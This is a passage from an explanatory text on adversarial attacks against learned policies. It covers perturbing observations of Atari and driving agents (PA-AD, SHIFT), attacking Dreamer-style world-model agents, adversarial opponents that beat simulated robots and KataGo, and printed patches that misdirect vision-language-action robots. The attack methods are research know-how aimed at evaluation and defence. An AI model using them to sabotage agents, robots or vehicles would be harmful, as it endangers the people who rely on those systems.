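The learned attacker has to output one number for every number the victim observes. That is 11 for Hopper and 111 for Ant, but 28,224 for a typical Atari policy, and training an attacker to produce whole images is very slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) simplified the problem by using the fact that a false observation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker decides how to shift at most 18 probabilities, which is much easier than designing an image.

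PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) has two parts. The *director* is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step it proposes a direction in which to shift the victim's action probabilities, such as "less up, more down". The *actor*, which isn't trained, uses the victim's gradients to find the perturbation within ε that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

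For the robot with the linear policy, the director would only have to choose between "towards a step forward" and "towards a step back". If it chose "back", the actor would lower the first three readings by 0.04 and raise the fourth by the same amount, exactly as FGSM does. Unlike FGSM, the director learns when a step back does lasting harm and when a step forward would do more.

Sun and colleagues proved that, in problems with finitely many states, the director can ignore all but the largest possible pushes. At least one of the most damaging policies that an attacker could turn the victim into is at the outer limit in some direction. The proof shows that the best director would produce the strongest attack, but not that training will find that director. PA-AD also requires the victim's weights, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker does not.

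Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks in all the Atari and MuJoCo environments they tried. Its advantage can disappear when the victim cleans up its observations before acting on them. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, tested PA-AD on the Atari game Freeway against DP-DQN, an agent with such a filter. With changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, PA-AD and PGD each reduced the agent's score to 29.0.

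### SHIFT: changing what an image shows

Sun, Liu and colleagues think these attacks fail against filters because they rarely change what a picture shows. In a driving simulator, PGD with a limit of 15/255 covers the street with visible noise, but the pedestrians on the crossing stay where they are, so a filter that removes the noise recovers the scene. Their own attack, SHIFT, has no limit on how much any pixel may change. It gives the victim a clean, plausible picture of a different scene.

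SHIFT generates pictures with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages until an image remains. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained the model on ordinary episodes to produce the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During an attack, they also adjust each stage in two ways. The first uses the victim's action-value function to lower Q(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the victim takes when it sees the picture s̃. The second keeps the picture realistic, using a separate network that was trained to compress and rebuild ordinary frames and makes larger errors on frames unlike those it learned from.

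One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true earlier frames, so it tends to keep most of the scene and remove or move a few things. For example, it may show the correct street to a car approaching a crossing but leave out the pedestrian. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the victim has already received, so it builds up a consistent but imaginary episode in which, for example, the car has already passed the crossing.

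The table gives average scores over ten runs with every frame under attack. The no-attack column is for the plain DQN agent. DMBP is another agent that uses a diffusion model to filter its observations.

| Environment | DQN, no attack | DQN, SHIFT-O | DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
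| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −318.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues say that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half in various environments. Freeway is a partial exception. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, which were trained for smoother or more cautious behaviour, scored at least 19.4 there under every version of the attack, or 57% of the plain agent's normal score.

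On Freeway they also compared SHIFT with other attacks against DP-DQN:

| Attack | Score | Steps on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, up to 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, up to 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% |
| PA-AD, up to 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotating the image changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did, but lowered its score by less than half as much relative to PGD's weaker setting. A tester who counted changed actions would have ranked these two attacks in the wrong order.

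In other runs, SHIFT could steer the victim on only a quarter of the steps, chosen by a rule like Lin and colleagues' but based on the gap in Q values. SHIFT-O then did much less damage in Doom, where the plain agent still scored 55.0. SHIFT-I remained strong, but the comparison favours it because the victim never saw a true frame. Between attacks, SHIFT-I stopped steering the frames towards bad actions but went on replacing them to keep its imaginary episode consistent.

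SHIFT assumes a powerful attacker, who must know the victim's policy and any defences, see the true state in real time, and have access to each environment to train a separate diffusion model for it. The attack is also not always hidden. SHIFT-O can make a pedestrian vanish from one frame to the next, which a victim that remembers the earlier frame might notice. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but a single true frame would expose it.

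The results are also weaker evidence about the victim's policy than the scores suggest. A driver who sees an empty crossing has no reason to brake, and if the false pictures are consistent, no policy that relies on that camera alone could do better. This is like knocking the robot over with a wind that no policy could withstand. A collision under SHIFT-I is good evidence that the car needs a second sensor, but weak evidence that the policy makes bad decisions with the information it has.

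### ARB4WM: policies built on a learned world model

Some agents, such as those in the Dreamer family, learn a model of their environment and train their policy on episodes simulated with it. One network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a second network predicts how this state will change. The latent state also carries information from earlier images, so a perturbed image can alter the agent's memory as well as its next action.

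*ARB4WM*, the benchmark from June 2026, tests four agents of this family on 20 simulated tasks, half of them robot-arm tasks such as closing a window and half control tasks such as walking or balancing a pole. It uses five attacks, each aimed at a different quantity inside the agent:

- *policy divergence* moves the action probabilities away from their normal values
- *policy entropy* makes the choice of action more random
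- *value suppression* lowers the agent's estimate of its future return
- *latent drift* moves the latent state away from its normal value
- *dynamics consistency* widens the gap between the latent state that the agent predicted and the one it infers from the new image

Each attack comes in a one-step version (FGSM) and a ten-step version (PGD). The benchmark averages results over 20 runs. Its main score is the average performance over a range of perturbation sizes, starting from zero, where 1 is the maximum.

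On the control tasks, the original Dreamer agent scored 0.804 under random noise and 0.402 under the dynamics-consistency attack. That attack and latent drift were each the most damaging in only 4 of the 80 pairs of agent and task, while value suppression was the most damaging in 32, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12. Policy divergence is the closest of the five to the usual attacks on action choice, so a tester who ran only that one would have missed the most damaging attack in 85% of cases. The success of value suppression is harder to explain, because the attacks take place after training, when the agent no longer learns from its value estimates. An image that lowers the agent's value estimate probably also distorts the latent state, which the policy uses to choose its actions.

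The benchmark also varies when the attack occurs, on four of the control tasks. Under the dynamics-consistency attack, Dreamer scored 0.585 when every frame was perturbed, 0.748 when only the first half of the episode was, and 0.802 when only the second half was. *ARB4WM* attributes the difference between the halves to errors that persist in the agent's memory. This may be right, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a walker that falls early loses more return than one that falls late. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by resetting the agent's memory at the halfway point and checking whether the agent recovers.

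Perturbing every second frame gave a score of 0.803, and perturbing every fourth frame gave 0.950, against 0.966 for random noise on the same frames. So attacking a quarter of the frames had almost no effect here, whereas Lin and colleagues' attack on a quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. The agents and tasks were different, but *ARB4WM* also spaces its perturbations evenly, while Lin and colleagues waited for moments that mattered. The score of 0.950 therefore doesn't show that these agents can withstand an attacker who chooses which quarter of the frames to perturb.

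Perturbations also transferred from one agent to another. On a target-reaching task, perturbations computed on the Dreamer-InfoNCE agent left the other three agents with an average score of about 0.23, while those computed on the original Dreamer agent left the others with about 0.45. Filtering the images, for example with JPEG compression, recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker took the filter into account.

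These experiments all took place in simulation, on one family of agents. Every attack computes its perturbations frame by frame, and none learns from the return at the end of the episode, unlike Zhang and colleagues' attacker and PA-AD. The scores are therefore best read as upper limits on how well these agents would do against a stronger attack.

### Recognising a weak attack

The return under any attack is likewise only an upper limit on the worst-case return. The tester can't measure how far below that limit the worst case lies, but there are often signs that an attack is weak.

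The clearest sign that an attack is weak is that a different attack with the same budget does more damage. Zhang and colleagues also attacked victims trained with SA-PPO, a method that makes a policy respond smoothly to small changes. Their SA-PPO Walker2d agent earned a return of 4,487 without an attack, 4,867 under random noise and 4,875 under the critic attack. The learned attacker reduced its return to 2,908, so a tester who had tried only random noise and the critic attack would have wrongly concluded that the agent was immune.

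An attack that does no more damage than random noise is also suspect. The critic attack did less damage than noise to the unprotected Walker2d and HalfCheetah agents, although other attacks exposed serious weaknesses in both.

Another sign is that an attack does less damage when it has more freedom, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments with temporally coupled attacks. On Freeway, SHIFT-I left the plain DQN agent with 12.2 points when it steered the agent on every frame, but 6.2 when it did so on only a quarter of the frames. The DP-DQN and DMBP agents showed the same pattern. This is probably because SHIFT looks for the worst action at each step without planning ahead, as in the corridor. PGD had a milder form of the problem on Freeway, where raising its limit from 1/255 to 15/255 did not increase the share of actions it changed.

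Even a tester who sees none of these signs should put more effort into the attack and check whether the return keeps falling. This means using more steps and more random starting points within the permitted range for PGD, and longer training, other settings and more seeds for a learned attacker. When Zhang and colleagues compared ways of training robust agents, they ran hundreds of attackers against each agent.

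Suppose an attacker trained against the balancing robot causes falls in 8% of episodes after one million training steps, 17% after two million and 18% after four million. Stopping at one million would have missed more than half of the falls. The rate barely rises after two million, so training this attacker for longer will probably add little. But if the other four attackers cause falls in only 2% or 3% of episodes, the tester was lucky to find this one and should train more attackers, because another seed might do better still.

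A flat curve can also mean that the attack isn't working. Against a DQN agent, for example, PGD makes no progress however many steps it takes, unless the tester first smooths the agent's output as Huang and colleagues did. The tester can check for a failing attack by removing the limit on ε. The attacker can then report a backward lean whenever the robot leans forward, and a robot whose policy uses its readings should soon fall. If the robot stays up, the attack code probably has a bug, or the policy is ignoring what it observes.

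## Attacking through an opponent's behaviour

Few real attackers can directly change what a policy observes, as Gleave complained to Filan. A pedestrian can't add noise to a car's camera, but can change what it records by stepping into the road. The behaviour of anyone who shares an environment with a policy determines part of what the policy observes. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to beat one fixed victim in this way.

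### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At each step the adversary chooses an action a and the victim an action b, and the next state depends on both. The victim's weights don't change, so it chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b | s). The adversary therefore faces the transition probabilities

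P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

As with a learned attack on observations, the frozen victim becomes part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary without access to the victim's weights. Holding the victim fixed is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults.

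An OpenAI team had trained the victims by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary from random weights with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as any victim. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

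### Four games between simulated robots

All four games took place in the MuJoCo simulator. Each player observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

In "You Shall Not Pass", a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

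In "Kick and Defend", a penalty shootout, the adversary played goalkeeper. It never stood up either, but it beat the median kicker more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

This tactic doesn't work in "Sumo Humans", where the player who falls first loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. It did poorly in "Sumo Ants", the same game played by four-legged robots.

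### Why falling over works

In most of the games, the adversary beat these victims by learning something more specific than strange behaviour. Gleave and colleagues checked this with an opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the two sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time, perhaps partly because a goalkeeper also wins when the kicker misses.

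*Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* also tested whether the adversary won by physically blocking the runner in You Shall Not Pass. The test masked the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a typical starting position. Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%, but the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had been physically blocking the runner, so seeing the adversary's body must have caused most of the runner's defeats. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average for having more information, but this runner did against the adversary.

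The adversary caused unusual activations in the victims' networks. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between observation and action. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations from other games were. The adversary's games produced the least probable activations. But activations from games against random opponents were only slightly more probable, and most victims beat random opponents easily, so unusual activations can't fully explain the adversary's success.

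The weak result in Sumo Ants may be due to the ant's simpler body. The victim observes 15 numbers describing an ant opponent's position and 24 describing a humanoid's, so a humanoid adversary has more to manipulate. Gleave and colleagues take the weaker result as support for the view that observing more such numbers makes a victim more vulnerable. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple than a two-legged one. A cleaner test would keep the humanoids and hide some of the opponent's joints from the victim.

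### What self-play leaves out

Self-play can fail to prepare a policy for hostile opponents, even though the policy faces one in every game. The *best response* to an opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper. A learner that trains only against its latest version moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the learner never becomes harder to beat.

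In theory, the learner can escape the cycle by responding to a mixture of all its earlier versions. The mixture then approaches playing each move one third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium.

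The distance from this ideal is called *exploitability*:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the average result that an opponent σ gets against π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, then v = 0 in rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Every player averages exactly 0 against a copy of itself, so a self-play score contains no information about exploitability. Nobody can compute the maximum in a large game, but any adversary that a tester trains gives a lower bound on it.

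In practice, self-play makes small improvements instead of finding the best response each time, as it ideally would, so it can settle where no small change helps either player, even though a large change would. A blocker that goes limp wins less than 1% of games, so self-play is likely to drop lying down early. Once neither player lies down, training no longer corrects a runner that handles a prone opponent badly. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversary from random weights, not from a trained blocker, so it could learn behaviour that the original pair had stopped trying.

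### Retraining the robots and attacking again

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the You Shall Not Pass runner against its adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A second version, trained against both opponents, lost less of that ability. The ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

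When Gleave and colleagues froze the retrained runners and ran the attack again, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall from a distance. The researchers saw this as partial progress, because the retrained runners no longer lost through confusion alone.

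These victims played below human level, so better training might have removed the weakness. Testing this required a victim much better than any human.

### The first attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

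KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Each *visit* in the search adds one position to the tree, so more visits mean more search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

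The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It trained on games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search differed from KataGo's only in how it predicted the opponent's replies. KataGo predicts them with the same network it uses to choose its own moves, while the adversary used KataGo's network. This required running that network on any position, but not seeing its weights. An adversary with random weights would lose every game to KataGo, so training started against old, weak versions. It moved to stronger versions whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, and later to versions with more search.

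The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It took one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used, a computer then scores the board as it stands. KataGo passed while the stray stones were still there, so the territory around them didn't count. Just before losing, KataGo predicted that it would win by 135 points on average.

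Human players might pass in the same position, because they normally agree to remove such stones before counting. But Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo follow human customs, and KataGo had trained on the rules they used for the test. The attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. But the patch also forced KataGo to move in some standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to win by setting up these standoffs.

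### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a further adversary against the patched program, and this one worked against KataGo with search. It beat the unpatched KataGo in 973 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. If the players alternate colours, perfect play gives each side half the wins, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 10% under a later estimate of KataGo's total.

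The attack has four steps:

1. The adversary places a small group that would normally have no chance of surviving.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It didn't, and played another 109 moves in a lost position. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays high even many moves after the loss has become irreversible.

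David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects the cause is that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and, in a ring, can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then overcount the ring's liberties, as someone walking a circular corridor might count the same doors several times, and rate the ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring of stones was closed in one and broken in the other, while the best move and the player in the lead stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few channels of the 26th layer. These results support the idea that rings cause KataGo to misevaluate positions, but they don't show that double counting is the reason.

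### How much search helps

Search should expose a bad move by playing out what follows. Giving the victim more search did lower the adversary's win rate, but slowly, from 97% at 4,096 visits per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

A search can detect the danger only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. In 25 games against KataGo with less search, KataGo's ring of stones was doomed an average of 6.4 moves before the adversary could capture it. In 25 games against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps. More search was enough to avoid most of the shallower ones. In ten positions where KataGo had made a mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a correct move in eight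 with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

The adversary was a weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the paper's authors, who was new to Go, also beat it. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human beginners beat the adversary. Earlier research had suggested that cycles like this become rarer in games such as Go as players improve.

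### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary also predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, so many of its predictions were wrong.

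A person can carry out the attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on the online server KGS, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website, lists 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs.

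People had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Wu knew that Go programs misjudged rings, but rings are rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce one in almost every game.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers introduced a mild form of adversarial training by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Wu had chosen many of those positions by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The win rate was still rising when they stopped training because of a conference deadline.

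Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by testing three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defence after it was in place, as a real attacker would. The table shows the results. The compute column gives the total computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

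| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Another new cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Same as above | 9% | 56% |
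| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | "Atari" | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 4,096 | Ninth-round cyclic | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | Same as above | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | New cyclic | 467% | 78% |

The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who had gradually raised the share of games that started from special positions to a few tenths of a percent. The "gift" adversary beat the December 2023 version without using a ring. The adversary set up a position where KataGo gave away two stones, apparently predicting that it would capture one in return. The rules of Go forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, so KataGo couldn't make the capture, and a group that it had evaluated as dead came back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves.

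In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift adversary and a new cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, longer ring and beat the May 2024 version. The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. Each figure comes from a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo was becoming weaker.

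For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim and training the adversary, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved victim. With a little search, each victim usually beat all the adversaries it had played so far.

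The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the ninth victim. It also beat every earlier victim at high levels of search, including three that had looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly. Stopping after one of those rounds would have given a false impression of success. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the undefended version won 66% of its games against the final victim.

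Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played against the intermediate victims. They called it the "atari" adversary, after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A tester who had only this adversary might have concluded that the victim was safe at high levels of search, where the ninth-round adversary still won more than half the games.

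The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page of the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

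A cyclic adversary beat this program too, in 78% of games. Most of the compute in the 467% figure had gone into training the original adversary. Retraining it took about 409 days on one GPU, compared with 563 for the victim. The difference matters because anyone with the full amount of compute could simply train a better Go program. Even without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. It loses to amateurs, so it should have won almost none, and the two types of network probably share the weakness. Tseng and colleagues mention a separate study of a network that combines both types, which was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

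An amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time, by capturing the small group inside the ring or by not offering the gift. Tseng and colleagues base one definition of robustness on this. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves without hindsight, would reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard.

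### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists a later version, from 25 May 2026, with bug fixes and better support for Macs. Neither a newer version number nor greater playing strength shows that the program now handles rings. A network could beat every adversary described here and still lose to one trained against it, as the May 2023 version did. To support a claim that a current KataGo network is robust, researchers would have to freeze it, train new adversaries against it and report how much computing power they used.

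### Weak victims or incomplete training

The robots of 2019 may have lost because they weren't good enough, but that doesn't explain why KataGo, which beats every human, loses 97% of games to a novice. Wang and colleagues report that a separate team led by Timbers also won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits and was at least as strong as a top professional.

A more careful version of this explanation is that KataGo has a specific defect in how it judges rings. Many Go programs have a similar defect with *ladders*, long forced sequences that human beginners learn early. KataGo's developers solved that problem by calculating ladder outcomes with ordinary code and giving the answer to the network. If the ring defect is the same kind of problem, someone may eventually fix it, and the attack results would reveal little about other policies.

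But the attacks didn't all use rings. One tricked KataGo into passing, and another made it give stones away. An early version of the cyclic adversary captured large groups that mostly weren't rings, though it failed when KataGo searched. Tseng and colleagues class most of the reliable attacks on defended programs as variants of the cyclic attack, while *Beyond the Board*, their own summary of the work, calls several of them "qualitatively new". Either label can be right, depending on how finely one divides the attacks. For the defender, it matters more that training on one variant did not protect the victim against the next, even when a human would have answered both the same way.

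The alternative explanation is that training makes a policy reliable only in the kinds of situation it covers, and that neither self-play nor a list of known attacks covers enough situations. The results for both the robots and the Go programs fit this explanation, because after each round of retraining the victim handled the attacks it had seen but lost to new ones.

The evidence doesn't show that this is a general limit on training. The four-legged robots held up fairly well, although a better attack might have beaten them. Almost all the evidence from Go concerns programs trained by AlphaZero-style self-play, and other methods try to reduce exploitability more directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation, for example, has produced programs that beat professional poker players, and researchers have applied a related approach to Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go.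 Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might find and remove weaknesses like the cyclic one, but did not test them. In a small enough game, a tester can compute the best response exactly and show that no weakness remains. Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is too large for this.

The defences also increased the computing power needed for attacks. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that beating the May 2023 version in 90% of games at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 processor-days, more than four times as many as the original adversary took. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the victims.

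The evidence so far favours incomplete coverage as the reason policies trained by self-play are vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether other training methods have the same problem. Researchers could test this by training a strong Go program with a method designed to reduce exploitability, then attacking it with the same algorithm. If the attack again succeeded with a tenth of the victim's computing power, the problem would extend beyond self-play. If it needed as much computing power as training a stronger Go program, self-play would be the more likely cause.

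## Testing policies that control robots and software agents

KataGo observes a Go board and can only place a stone or pass. A household robot that follows written instructions observes whatever is in front of its camera, and an office assistant built on a language model reads e-mails from strangers. The robot and the assistant also choose actions from observations, so they are policies, and a tester can freeze and attack them as Gleave and Wang's teams did. But many such systems learned their tasks without reinforcement learning, so attacks on them are evidence about systems that act in general, not about reinforcement learning.

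### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* receives a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a movement. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) divides such a model into four parts, following the design of OpenVLA, a widely used model with public weights:

a = f_act( f_llm( f_prj( f_v(x) ), c ) )

The vision encoder f_v turns the image x into lists of numbers that describe its regions. The projector f_prj converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model f_llm processes them together with the instruction c, and the action head f_act turns the result into a movement a. For a robot arm, the movement is typically seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the calculation.

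OpenVLA and π₀, another common model, learned by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations, without a reward. Some developers then add reinforcement learning and reward the robot for completing tasks. *RobustVLA* (2025) concludes that rewarding success alone isn't enough to make a model cope with disturbances. When its experiments added random noise to the robot's actions, π₀ completed 77.5% of tasks at the lowest of three noise levels and 18.4% at the highest, with an average of 46.1% across all three. RWR and ARFM, two methods that use rewards, averaged 48.7% and 50.1%. A separate paper, also called *RobustVLA* (2025), tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that models hardened against visual changes were no more robust to the other kinds.

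These models can fail without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made ordinary changes to simulated tasks and found that moving the camera or the robot's starting position sharply lowered success. Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest effects, an average drop of 25.3 percentage points, apparently because the models rely less on the instruction than expected and infer the task from the scene. If rewording changes little, the tester may therefore be altering something the policy does not use. Giving the robot an instruction for a different task in the same scene would help show whether the policy uses the instruction.

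### Printed patches

An attacker who can't reach the robot's software can still put a printed picture, called an adversarial patch, in front of its camera. *When Robots Obey the Patch* writes this as

x̃ₜ = P(xₜ, δ, Tₜ),  with area(δ) ≤ ρ

P pastes the patch δ into the image xₜ at the position and angle Tₜ. The budget ρ limits the patch's area but not its colours. The attacker can't change the patch once it is printed, so they search for a single δ that works across many images and placements. This threat model avoids most of Gleave's objection to attackers who rewrite sensor readings.

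The attacks differ in their objectives. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) maximises the distance between the correct movement and the one the robot makes when the patch is in view. This is a problem when one patch has to disrupt many tasks, because a push to the left that ruins one task may help with another. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) therefore maximises the change in the model's internal values just before it outputs an action, without choosing a particular wrong movement. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) disrupts the match between the model's internal descriptions of the image and of the instruction, which doesn't require knowing how the rest of the model works.

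Other studies vary the attacker's aim or knowledge. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a natural-looking patch to steer the robot towards a movement the attacker chose. One version needs the model's gradients, and another needs only the model's output actions. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the start of a run, then kept the patch fixed for the rest. The attack still significantly reduced success in simulation and on a real robot.

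Most of these quantities are proxies for failure. A bigger change in the robot's actions does not necessarily do more harm, as the SHIFT experiments with rotated images showed. An attacker trained on the outcome of whole episodes might do more damage.

Printed patches can also be used to attack physical robots. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), PiPER robot arms completed an average of 20.3% of their tasks with adversarial patches in view. A defence learned on other tasks raised this to 45.8%. An unfamiliar object may be enough to make the robot fail, so a tester should also put a harmless picture of the same size in the same place to find out how many failures the pattern itself causes.

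### Signs that a drone or a car can read

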